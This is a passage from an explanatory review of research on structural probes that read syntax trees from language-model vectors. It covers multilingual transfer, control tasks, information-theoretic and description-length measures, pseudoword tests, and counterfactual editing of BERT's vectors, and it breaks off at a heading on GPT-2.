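Someya and colleagues also looked for a link between this order and agreement. They gave BERT 1,000 minimal pairs in which a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. They scored each sentence by masking its words one at a time and combining the probabilities BERT gave them. The grammatical sentence scored higher in 984 pairs with BERT-base and 983 with BERT-large. In BERT-base, the macro edges tended to emerge earlier in the failures than in the successes, and in BERT-large they tended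 to emerge later. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best range of layers for connecting the subject to the verb, and that errors occur in both models when the connection is made outside that range.

This evidence is thin because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns. The example failures are also odd. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so attaching the verb to the wrong noun would still give the right verb form. Something other than a misplaced edge must have lowered the probability of the correct sentence.

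### One subspace for several languages

Multilingual BERT's training did not require it to represent the syntax of different languages in the same way. Chi and colleagues tested whether it does by training a probe on some languages and applying it to others. They used 11 languages, all annotated in Universal Dependencies. The table gives UUAS for four of them and the average for all 11. The baseline for each language is the word-order chain or the untrained model, whichever scored higher.

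| Probe trained on | English | Czech | Indonesian | Chinese | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.4 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 44.2 | 54.9 |
| Best single other language | 65.4 | 74.7 | 69.0 | 51.1 | 68.5 |
| All ten other languages | 68.9 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| All 11 languages | 75.9 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 57.8 | 74.1 |
| The same language | 80.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 76.8 |

On average, a probe trained only on other languages improved on the baseline about 70% as much as a probe trained on the test language. The figure was about half for English and only a third for Chinese, so the subspaces overlap a good deal, but unevenly.

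Similar word order could explain some of this transfer. Chi and colleagues tested this with French, which places some adjectives before the noun and others after it. They trained probes on languages that almost always use one order, then measured how often the probes found the French edges between adjective and noun. Probes trained on adjective-first languages found 84% of the French edges in that order and 86% of those in the reverse order, which was rare in their training data. The shared subspace therefore can't just record which word comes first. Chi and colleagues could not rule out, for every pair of languages, that shared word fragments explain part of the transfer.

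They also examined the difference vectors B(hᵢ − hⱼ) between heads and dependents. Although the probe was trained only on distances, in a two-dimensional plot these vectors formed clusters that largely matched the grammatical relations of Universal Dependencies. Subjects were separate from objects, for example, and the same relation in different languages fell in the same cluster. Some clusters did not match these relations. Adjectives before the noun were separate from those after it, and phrases such as "in the room" tended to cluster with subjects when they came near the start of a sentence and with objects when they came elsewhere.

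This evidence is weaker than the transfer scores. Chi and colleagues judged the clusters by eye in t-SNE plots, which can distort distances and exaggerate groupings. When they plotted the same vectors with principal component analysis, a simpler linear method, they saw no significant trends. The 2024 polar probe, which is trained on labels, later provided quantitative evidence that the direction of an edge encodes its type.

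### Which tree the probe recovers

Since a probe learns from annotated trees, its score also depends on how linguists chose to draw them. Kulmizev and colleagues compared Universal Dependencies (UD), which connects content words directly, with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which gives function words a larger role. In "the dog has chased the cat", the root is *chased* under UD and *has* under SUD.

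They extracted directed trees under both schemes in their 13 languages and scored them by the percentage of words with the correct head. With multilingual BERT, the UD trees scored 3 points higher at layer 7 and 4 points higher on the weighted average of layers. In Italian and Japanese the difference was more than 10 points. The other scheme scored higher in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mostly in the first and last few layers. UD trees also scored higher overall with ELMo.

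Kulmizev and colleagues first checked whether SUD trees are harder to parse. They trained full parsers, which could also adjust BERT, and these did about equally well on both schemes, with 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. Tree height, however, did predict UD's advantage. SUD trees have an average height of 5.9 edges, compared with 4.2 for UD, because function words add extra levels. The more the conversion from UD to SUD increased the height of a language's trees, the larger UD's advantage was, with a correlation of 0.82. Trees in Basque, Finnish and Turkish hardly change because these languages use word endings for much of what other languages express with separate function words.

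This makes it hard to conclude that BERT's own representation of syntax is closer to UD. The structural probe has to fit every distance and depth in the tree with one linear map, and taller trees contain larger values to fit. The difference could come from the probe's difficulty with tall trees as much as from the way BERT organises a sentence. The parser comparison doesn't settle this, because the parsers weren't limited to one linear map. The two schemes also agree on most relations, including subjects and objects, so a probe can score highly on both.

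### Distances that the annotated tree does not predict

Chen and Chin approached the question from the other direction. Instead of comparing two annotated trees, they looked for cases in which the annotated distance stays the same but the probe's distance changes. They trained probes with 64 dimensions on English web text annotated in UD, and then applied them, without further training, to 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

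| Type of embedded clause | Example | Words of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | him, eat |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | him, eat |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | he, ate |

In the intended analysis, the embedded subject is one edge from its verb in the bare, finite and infinitival clauses. Yet compared with the bare clause, the probe's distance between them was shorter in the finite clause and longer in the infinitival one. This held at most layers in each of the 13 models. The shifts were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on distances of around 2 or 3.

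The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance in the infinitival clause, but not the shorter one in the finite clause, where subject and verb are adjacent just as in the bare clause. The amount of structure in the clause can't explain the shorter distance either, if more structure always means more distance.

Chen and Chin base their own explanation on the Minimalist Program, a theory of grammar associated with Noam Chomsky. In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases and closes off most of each phase once it is complete. In their analysis, a finite clause is a phase that contains both the subject and the verb. An infinitival clause has a smaller phase boundary between the subject and the verb, and no larger embedded phase around them. A bare clause has neither. If a model represents words in the same completed phase as closer together, the distance between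 subject and verb should shrink in finite clauses and grow in infinitival ones.

They offer this as one possible account, but it needs assumptions beyond phase theory, which restricts what a grammar can do across a boundary and doesn't address distances between vectors. The finite clause also contains the same smaller boundary as the infinitival one, so the enclosing phase must reduce the distance between the two words by more than that boundary increases it.

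The controls also leave simpler explanations possible. The main verbs differ between conditions, so a further comparison used *expect* in both ("What did she expect he ate?"). The infinitival distance was again longer than the finite one in all 13 models. But in four models, the median finite distance was now slightly longer than the bare one, so these models no longer showed the reversal that had ruled out the simpler accounts. The remaining difference between infinitival and finite clauses could come from the word *to*.

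The annotated tree is also open to question. Chen and Chin checked their distances with an automatic parser that uses a related scheme, and it assigned the same distance between subject and verb across all three conditions in 98.8% of sets. But they acknowledge that another analysis attaches *him* to *expect*, two edges from *eat*. If the annotators of the training treebank followed that analysis, the probe would have learned from the trees to predict a shorter distance in finite clauses.

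To avoid relying only on comparisons between different strings, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run. They ran the model on a question with an infinitival clause, replaced the vector at *expect* in an early layer with that of a verb such as *think* from a finite question, and let the later layers run. The words *him to eat* stayed the same. Under their account, the distance between *what* and *him* should grow, because the inserted verb signals an extra phase boundary between them, and the distance between *him* and *eat* should shrink. Patching in the reverse direction should have the opposite effects.

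All four shifts went as predicted in eight of the 13 models. In three others, only one direction of patching moved both distances as predicted, and in the remaining two neither did. Swapping in another verb of the same class had smaller effects with no consistent sign. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for the exceptions.

The result shows that the main verb's vector influences the distances between later words, and that this influence isn't a general stretching or shrinking of the space. The result doesn't show that phases are responsible, because *think* and *expect* differ in every expectation they create about the clause that follows. Chen and Chin measured only distances between vectors, so they leave open whether the models' predictions depend on this structure. They point to a comparison of 32 models in which probe accuracy did not predict performance on minimal pairs.

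## What else can produce a high probe score

A structural probe learns from thousands of annotated trees, so its score reflects its own training as well as the vectors. The probe could also use clues that accompany syntax, such as word meanings or the tendency of words to attach to nearby words. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning used baselines to address the crudest of these explanations. Researchers have since tested others by changing the labels, the measure or the sentences.

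### Probes that learn the task themselves

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also training a probe on labels unrelated to grammar, to measure how well the probe can learn a task by itself.

The control task for part-of-speech tagging gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so *keys* might be a preposition in every sentence. In edge prediction, the probe picks each word's head, and the control task gives every word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If *keys* had the "first" rule and *cabinet* the "last" rule, the correct answers in "The keys to the cabinet rust" would be *The* for *keys* and *rust* for *cabinet*.

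No language model could have learned these assignments from text, so the probe has to memorise the answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on the Penn Treebank, using word vectors from ELMo's first trained layer. The simplest probe for part-of-speech tags was linear. The simplest probe for dependency edges was bilinear and scored each pair of words by hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' vectors and A is a single learned matrix. The other probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

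| Probe | Tags (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | Edges (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For tags, adding a hidden layer gained 0.1 points of accuracy and lost more than 20 points of selectivity. For edges the gain in accuracy was larger, at 3 to 5 points, but it is hard to interpret, because the probe with one hidden layer learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the real heads. (The selectivities for tags and edges aren't comparable with each other, since three rules are easier to memorise than 45 tags.)

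Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units cut accuracy on the tag control from 92.8% to 80.6% but left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%. Dropout (randomly switching off units during training) was the most common way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Tagging accuracy was slightly higher from ELMo's first trained layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the linear probe was less selective on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes exploit it. An untrained network came within 0.3 points of the second layer's accuracy, but with a selectivity of only 20.6.

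None of these figures is for the structural probe. The closest relative in the table is the bilinear probe, as one can see by multiplying out the distance formula:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = hᵢᵀMhᵢ + hⱼᵀMhⱼ − 2hᵢᵀMhⱼ, where M = BᵀB

The last term in the structural probe's expanded squared distance is a bilinear score with a symmetric matrix. The probe also has to fit every distance in the sentence at once, which probably leaves it less room to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control can't test this, because words that attach to themselves don't form a tree, so they have no tree distances. An equivalent control would have to derive a whole random tree from the identities of the words.

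In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks. The best possible probe for a control task is a look-up table that returns the label each word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

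The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that the hidden-layer probe often labelled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. They suspect the probe combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that the model did not represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe is more accurate overall, so researchers who want to avoid misreading the vectors should use an even more accurate one.

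*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method prompts the language model for a label instead of fitting a separate classifier to the model's vectors. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective method in the comparison. Another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

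Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim is too strong, because selectivity only guards against probes that memorise individual words. A selective probe could still depend on word meaning or on how close together the words are.

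A control has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, the probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat it in all 50 cases in the main analysis. A similar control for syntax would compare word pairs at the same linear distance.

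### Whether information is the right measure

Pimentel and colleagues also make a more radical objection, which concerns what a probe measures in the first place. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which the vectors R reduce uncertainty about a grammatical label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the vectors, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

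The proof has two steps. First, BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing the sentence can't add information about its label, so the vectors contain at most as much information about the label as the sentence does. Second, if no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain at least as much information about the label as the sentence does. The two amounts are therefore equal.

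Pimentel and colleagues apply this argument to labels, but the same steps work for whole trees. They also work for a network with random weights, provided that its vectors are unique too. By this measure, training a language model adds no information, so the 17-point gap in UUAS between ELMo's first trained layer and its untrained counterpart must reflect something other than the amount of information.

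Pimentel and colleagues also conclude from this argument that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, which reverses the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's average error, measured in bits, is never less than the true remaining uncertainty, so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues see a false dichotomy in asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

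They then used deep probes in eleven languages to estimate how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. In English, the relation between a word and its head has an uncertainty of 4.48 bits. FastText vectors left 1.00 bit of this and BERT's left 0.45, a gain of 0.55 bits, or about 12% of the total. No other language had a gain as large. For part-of-speech tags, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages, always by less than 9%. In the other six, the measured gain was negative, which is impossible in theory because a perfect probe could recover the word from BERT's vector. The negative gains arose because real probes learn from limited data.

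The 12% looks small partly because Pimentel and colleagues divide by the total uncertainty, most of which the words alone remove. BERT's vectors removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. The task also gives the probe each word with its correct head, so the probe only has to name the relation. Given that *keys* attaches to *rust*, it can often predict "subject" from the two words. The structural probe has to find that edge among fifteen pairs, and these estimates don't show how much fixed word vectors would help with that.

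The usual reply to the proof is that probes measure how easy the information is to extract. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original but is useless without the key. Later layers of a language model can likewise use only the information that their own limited operations can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and suggest that simple probes may show whether information is arranged so that other components can use it. But they object that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction, and that counting a probe's layers does not define it.

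### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that comes closer to such a definition. It is the number of bits that someone who has the vectors and their correct labels would need to send the labels to someone who has only the vectors. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, a probe soon learns to predict them and the message is short.

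In one version, the sender divides the data into blocks. There is no trained probe for the first block, so each of its labels takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the first block and use its predictions to encode the second, retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

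description length = t₁ log₂ K − sum over later blocks of log₂ p(correct labels | probe trained on earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. The invented example below has 800 words, eight possible labels, and two models. A probe learns faster from one model's vectors than from the other's.

| Words | Model A, bits per label | Model A, total | Model B, bits per label | Model B, total |
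|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| 101–200 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| All | | 600 | | 950 |

By the last block the probes predict equally well, so a test of final accuracy might find no difference between the models. The description length is 600 bits for model A and 950 bits for model B, compared with 2,400 bits without a probe. Model B's is longer because the probe needs many more examples to learn the pattern from its vectors.

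Another version sends the trained probe as part of the message. The description length is then the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights plus the number needed to encode the labels given the probe. A large probe may predict thousands of arbitrary labels perfectly by memorising them, but its weights take many bits to encode.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's tasks and their two-hidden-layer probe with default settings, which has low selectivity. They report that description length gives more stable results than accuracy, without the tuning that a selective probe requires. This addresses much of the concern about capacity, because description length takes into account how much a probe has to learn.

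Description length still depends on the kind of probe, and it doesn't show which pattern allowed the labels to be encoded in fewer bits. If word meanings predict the edges, they shorten the encoding just as syntax would. The measure also requires a probability for every label. A structural probe produces distances instead, so a researcher would first have to assume how its errors are distributed.

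### Word meaning

In an ordinary sentence, word meanings often suggest the syntax tree. A reader who knows only that a sentence contains *dog*, *chased* and *cat* can guess which words belong together. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed these meanings to test how far probes depend on them.

They took the test sentences of an English web treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. "The keys to the cabinet rust" might become "The plords to the snib drail". Each pseudoword had the same detailed part of speech as the word it replaced and took regular English endings. They kept the word order and function words, so the sentences retained most of the devices that mark syntax in English. They also kept any word that had no matching pseudoword.

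They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They scored the structural probe by DSpr and its parser version by UUAS. If the probes relied only on syntax, their scores should not have changed.

All the scores fell, with the parser's UUAS dropping by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. The parser still beat every baseline, and with BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than fastText vectors combined with word positions.

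The structural probe did worse relative to its baselines. The strongest baseline ignored the words and gave all sentences of the same length the same tree, built from the most common edges in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline in DSpr shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the word-order chain's 0.584.

The strength of such a simple baseline is a reason to be cautious about high probe scores. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are far more common than others, so guessing common shapes can raise the score. If the trees also had directions and 36 relation labels, there would be about a billion possibilities, and guessing common shapes would help much less.

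The experiment shows that these probes use word meaning, but it doesn't measure how much syntax the models represent, a distinction Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also make. Their probes had not seen pseudowords in training, so the drop in scores may reflect a weakness of the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on pseudowords, but the researchers did not have enough of them.

The way the test handled split words probably also exaggerates the drop. When a model split a word into fragments, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first fragment's vector, and pseudowords are likely to split more often than ordinary words. The problem would be worst for GPT-2, because its vector for the first fragment of *plords* would contain nothing about the rest of the word, including the plural ending. This may partly explain why GPT-2 fell below the chain.

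Choosing the right tree sometimes also depends on meaning. In "she ate the pasta with a fork", we attach "with a fork" to *ate* because of what *fork* means. After the substitution, "she drailed the snib with a plord" has two equally good trees, but the test accepts only the one from the original sentence, so even a perfect parser would lose points. Without scores from people on the same sentences, we can't tell how many of the 15.4 points are due to this ambiguity.

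### Nearness, depth and predictability

Most dependencies in English are short, so a probe could score well by strongly favoring nearby words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the structural probe and their own polar probe for this bias. They trained both on English web text, at layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and recorded whether each true edge appeared in the recovered tree.

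Probe accuracy fell as the linear distance between the two words grew and as the head's tree depth increased. At depth 10, the probes did about as well as the model's raw vectors with no probe. The surprisal of the two words, which measures how improbable they were in context under the model, made little difference.

These factors overlap in natural text, because deep edges can also be long or contain rare words. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore generated 80,000 sentences to vary the factors separately. They increased the distance between subject and verb with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because the polar probe also trains on the type and direction of edges.

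Nesting one clause inside another, as in "The cat that the fox chases moves", varies depth at a constant distance, because the innermost subject and verb are always adjacent. In tests on this innermost pair, accuracy fell as the number of levels grew. Within such sentences, however, inner pairs were easier than outer ones, which are further apart, so distance seems to matter more than depth.

A decline with distance could occur without a shortcut, since a model may represent long dependencies less well, and people also find them harder. The errors on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet rust" are more revealing. With only one prepositional phrase before the verb, the polar probe tended to connect the verb both to its subject and to the noun next to it. A tree with edges from *rust* to both *keys* and *cabinet* can't also contain the correct edge between those two nouns, because the three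 edges would form a loop. The problem was milder in BERT, which can use words on both sides of a given word.

The probe did better when the two nouns differed in number. It recovered the subject more often in "The keys to the cabinet rust" than in "The keys to the cabinets rust", where either noun could agree with the verb. It did worse when the verb form was ungrammatical. The distances it measures therefore seem to depend partly on agreement. Number has the opposite effect on next-word prediction, where a second noun with the same number as the subject makes the model more confident of the correct verb form.

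Diego-Simón and colleagues give several possible reasons for the bias towards nearby words. The probe's training data contain mostly edges between adjacent words, so the probe may have learned the bias from the treebank. The model might instead encode syntax in a non-linear form that a linear map distorts, or fail to encode some of the structure. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Training a probe on sentences with more edges between distant words would test the first one.

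Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should handle nonsensical sentences better than long or deep ones. This suggestion and the surprisal result could both be consistent with the pseudoword experiment, because an unexpected English word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, while a pseudoword has neither. Probe performance could therefore depend on whether a word is familiar but not on how predictable it is.

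### Scores for each grammatical relation

UUAS counts every edge equally, so common relations dominate it. Kulmizev and Nivre had warned that such aggregate scores treat syntax as a single phenomenon. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues broke the score down into 42 relations. They trained 64-dimensional structural probes on the Penn Treebank with BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B. Each model's best overall score was between 76% and 82%.

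The table describes two of the best-recovered relations and two of the worst.

| Relation | Example of an edge | Edges in training data | Distance that covers 90% of edges | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | *as*–*well* in "as well as" | 1,393 | 1 | among the best |
| Passive auxiliary | *was*–*stolen* | 7,448 | 2 | among the best |
| Parataxis | *rusted*–*buy* in "The keys rusted: buy new ones" | 1,643 | 17 | among the worst |
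| Adverbial clause | *rusted*–*rained* in "The keys rusted because it rained" | 6,210 | 17 | among the worst |

Frequency can't explain the difference, because each poorly recovered relation is about as common as one of the well-recovered ones. These failures also have little effect on the overall score. A probe that missed every adverbial clause in the treebank would lose less than a point of UUAS, because adverbial clauses and parataxis together make up only about 1% of the training edges. Articles, adjectives and noun compounds, which are nearly always close to their heads, make up more than a quarter.

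Distance explains much of the variation in accuracy between relations, but its effect differs from one relation to another. For negation and auxiliaries, accuracy fell almost exactly in line with the logarithm of distance. For clauses that complement a verb, as in "I think the keys rust", accuracy hardly changed with distance, even though their edges are among the longest.

The other factor is the diversity of the words that serve as heads. Articles always attach to nouns, for example, while a conjunction can attach to almost anything. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this with a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

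head diversity = −sum over heads x of p(x) log₂ [sum over heads y of Z(x,y) p(y)]

where p(x) is how often x is the head in that relation. Z(x,y) is the cosine similarity of the two words' fastText vectors, with negative values set to zero. Take a relation with two equally common heads. If the heads are unrelated, the diversity is 1 bit, as with ordinary entropy. With a similarity of 0.5 it is −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.42 bits, and with a similarity of 1 it is zero.

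They then fitted a regression to the scores of the 42 relations, weighted by how many edges each has. For BERT-base it is

predicted score = 1.045 − 0.082 × head diversity − 0.252 × mean log distance + 0.163 × spread of log distance

Each additional bit of head diversity is associated with a score about 8 points lower at the same distance. The three factors account for 74% of the variation in BERT-base and 61% to 75% in the other four models, with the same signs in all five models. Using BERT's own vectors instead of fastText to measure similarity made almost no difference. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

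Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on abstraction. They argue that a model with a fully abstract representation of "adverbial clause" would represent the relation equally well with any words, so sensitivity to the choice of heads suggests that the representation is tied to particular vocabulary.

The regression can't establish that, because the relations with diverse heads include many that link whole clauses, which may be difficult for other reasons. The limit could also come from the probe, which has to use one linear map for every head. A model might represent the relation consistently but in slightly different directions for different kinds of head, and a more flexible probe would then recover it. Vigneaux and colleagues also trained only one probe for each layer they examined, so they can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

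### A model trained on shuffled text

None of these tests rules out that the treebank itself produces the patterns. Vigneaux and colleagues checked this with a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. Such a model can learn which words tend to occur together, but not how English arranges them.

Its best UUAS was 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. The effect of distance almost disappeared, and fixed expressions went from being among the best-recovered relations to among the worst. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the patterns in the other models are neither artefacts of the scoring method nor properties of the treebank alone. If they are right, word co-occurrence isn't enough to produce a high score, and the model has to learn from word order.

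The score is suspiciously low, however. A random tree over n words contains on average 2/n of the true edges, or 10% for a 20-word sentence. The shuffled model is therefore at about chance in every layer, including the lowest. Yet ELMo's layer 0, which represents only the identity of each word, reached 26.8% with a structural probe on the same treebank. Shuffling should not remove word identity, so a probe on the shuffled model should score similarly. Part of the drop may come from a failure to fit the probe to this model's vectors. A control with the same architecture and random weights could help detect such a failure.

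## Whether the model uses the tree that the probe reads

Even a structural probe that passed every control would describe only the vectors at one layer. Later layers might not use the directions that B picks out, just as the invented model did not use position 212.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, ask whether the probe's output and the model's prediction depend on the same features of the vectors. To find out, a researcher can change the features that the probe depends on and see whether the prediction changes too.

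### Rewriting the tree

Their method needs a sentence with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If she saw that both were falling, the missing word is *were*, and *dog* attaches to *boy*, one edge away. If she saw the boy and, separately, the dog was falling, the missing word is *was*. *Dog* then attaches to *falling*, and *falling* and *boy* both attach to *saw*, so *dog* and *boy* are three edges apart.

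The procedure then has five steps:

1. Run the sentence through BERT up to a chosen layer and store the vectors.
2. Apply a probe trained on that layer, and measure the error between its distances and those of one of the two trees.
3. Calculate how the error depends on each number in the vectors, and move every number slightly in the direction that reduces it. The probe's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat step 3 until the error stops falling.
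5. Put the changed vectors back into BERT, run the remaining layers, and record the probabilities for the missing word.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same gradient descent that trains a probe, but applied to the vectors:

new vectors = old vectors − step size × gradient of loss(probe output, chosen tree)

The results are called counterfactual vectors because they represent what the vectors would have been if the sentence had the chosen tree. The experimenters make one set for each tree. If the later layers use the same information as the probe, the vectors for the first tree should make *were* more likely and those for the second should make *was* more likely, even though the words of the sentence are the same.

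Tucker and colleagues ran this test on BERT-large with 243 sentences of this kind. They also used 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where an adverb such as *immediately* fits if the vet ran, and a pronoun such as *she* fits if the dog scratched the vet. Edits through distance probes moved the predictions in the expected direction on both sets. With a three-layer, non-linear distance probe, editing toward the tree for *were* raised the probability of plural verbs more than editing toward the tree for *was*, at every layer from 4 to 21. Edits through a linear distance probe, the kind Hewitt and Manning introduced, had the same effect, but weaker.

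Edits through the depth probe had little effect, even though the two trees also differ in depth (*dog* is two edges from the root in one and three in the other). Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT seems to use a representation of syntax based on distance. The non-linear probes were better aligned with what the model uses, which they argue bears on the dispute over how complex a probe should be.

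Gradient descent may have found edits that change the model's output without meaning anything, just as it can find imperceptible changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Tucker and colleagues reply that such attacks push a network towards a wrong answer, while their edits push it towards one of two valid readings. Comparing the results for the two trees also helps to answer the objection, because general damage to the vectors should not favour *were* after one edit and *was* after the other.

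Editing the tree may also change information that accompanies it. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a probe's distances depend partly on whether nouns and verbs agree in number. An edit that brings *boy* and *dog* closer together might therefore add a direct signal for "plural", which would favour *were* even if the model didn't use the tree. The sentences about the vet are less prone to this problem because they contrast an adverb with a pronoun. But the edit still changes many distances at once, and the model may respond to only one of them.

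The same method failed on a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. One set of sentences had the form "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by a question about who was desperate. If *who* refers to both groups, the answer should start at *The smart women*, and otherwise at *rich men*. The choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of tree. Yet the probe recovered the intended trees from the edited vectors. This suggested that the question-answering model did not use those trees, though Tucker and colleagues said they could not prove it.

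### When the probe and the model use different copies

A year later, a group that included all three researchers found an explanation for such failures. A model may store the same syntactic information more than once (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*).

Suppose two numbers in a vector, *a* and *b*, are both 1 for one tree and 0 for the other, and the later layers use only *a*. A probe can predict the tree perfectly from *b* alone. If training gives the probe a weight of zero on *a*, its gradient with respect to *a* is also zero, so the edit changes *b* from 1 to 0 and leaves *a* at 1. The probe then predicts the other tree, but the model's prediction stays the same. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not use syntax.

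To test whether BERT's vectors contain such duplicates, the researchers split each 768-number vector in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth. In the original BERT-base, the estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half and 2.6 for the second (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The whole vector would have had about 4.8 nats if the halves contained separate information, but the estimate was 2.7, so most of the information in one half is also in the other. The researchers found the same pattern in two models trained further for other tasks. This shows that duplicates exist, but not that the probe and the model use different ones.

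Their solution is the dropout probe, which sets a random selection of the vector's numbers to zero during training and changes the selection with every batch. In the example, a probe that relied only on *b* would fail whenever *b* was zeroed, so it learns to use *a* as well. The researchers switch the dropout off before making an edit, and the gradient then changes both numbers. If the model uses syntax at all, the numbers it uses should be among those the probe has learned to use.

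With this change, depth edits also moved the original model's predictions. In the question-answering model, edits at layer 2 shifted the probabilities by at most 2% through a standard distance probe and by about 20% through a probe with a dropout rate of 0.5. These figures are for sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall"; the effects were smaller for ambiguous relative clauses and prepositional phrases. Part of the reversal came from longer training. Even without dropout, edits through a distance probe trained for up to 100 passes through the data had a small effect on this model, and the effect shrank when training stopped at the earlier study's limit of 30.

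Dropout made the probes less accurate at recovering trees, so the probe with the best score is not necessarily the best one for finding out what a model uses. The researchers do not discuss the risk that dropout may increase false positives as it reduces false negatives. This could happen because intervening with a probe that uses every number correlated with the tree will change more information that merely accompanies the tree.

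Tucker and colleagues also used edits to correct the question-answering model. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", the verb shows that the cabinet was green. They edited the vectors at layer 4 towards the correct tree and asked the model what was green. Its scores improved, usually by more with dropout probes. The gains may have been modest. On a small validation set, the best layer-4 F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) was 73.4 with a standard probe and 75.8 with dropout. The test shows that the later layers can benefit from a better tree, but not that they relied on one before the edit, because the experimenters supplied the structure that determines the answer.

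In two further models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even edits made with dropout probes never shifted the answers to the ambiguous sentences by more than 1%. One of these models had been trained on examples designed to discourage shortcuts, and it scored 99% on items such as "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply that the actor danced. Editing its vectors towards the correct tree did not change this score, but there was almost no room for improvement. It would have been more informative to edit the vectors towards a tree in which *actor* is the subject of *danced* and see whether the model then gave the wrong answer.

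### Unfinished trees in GPT-2

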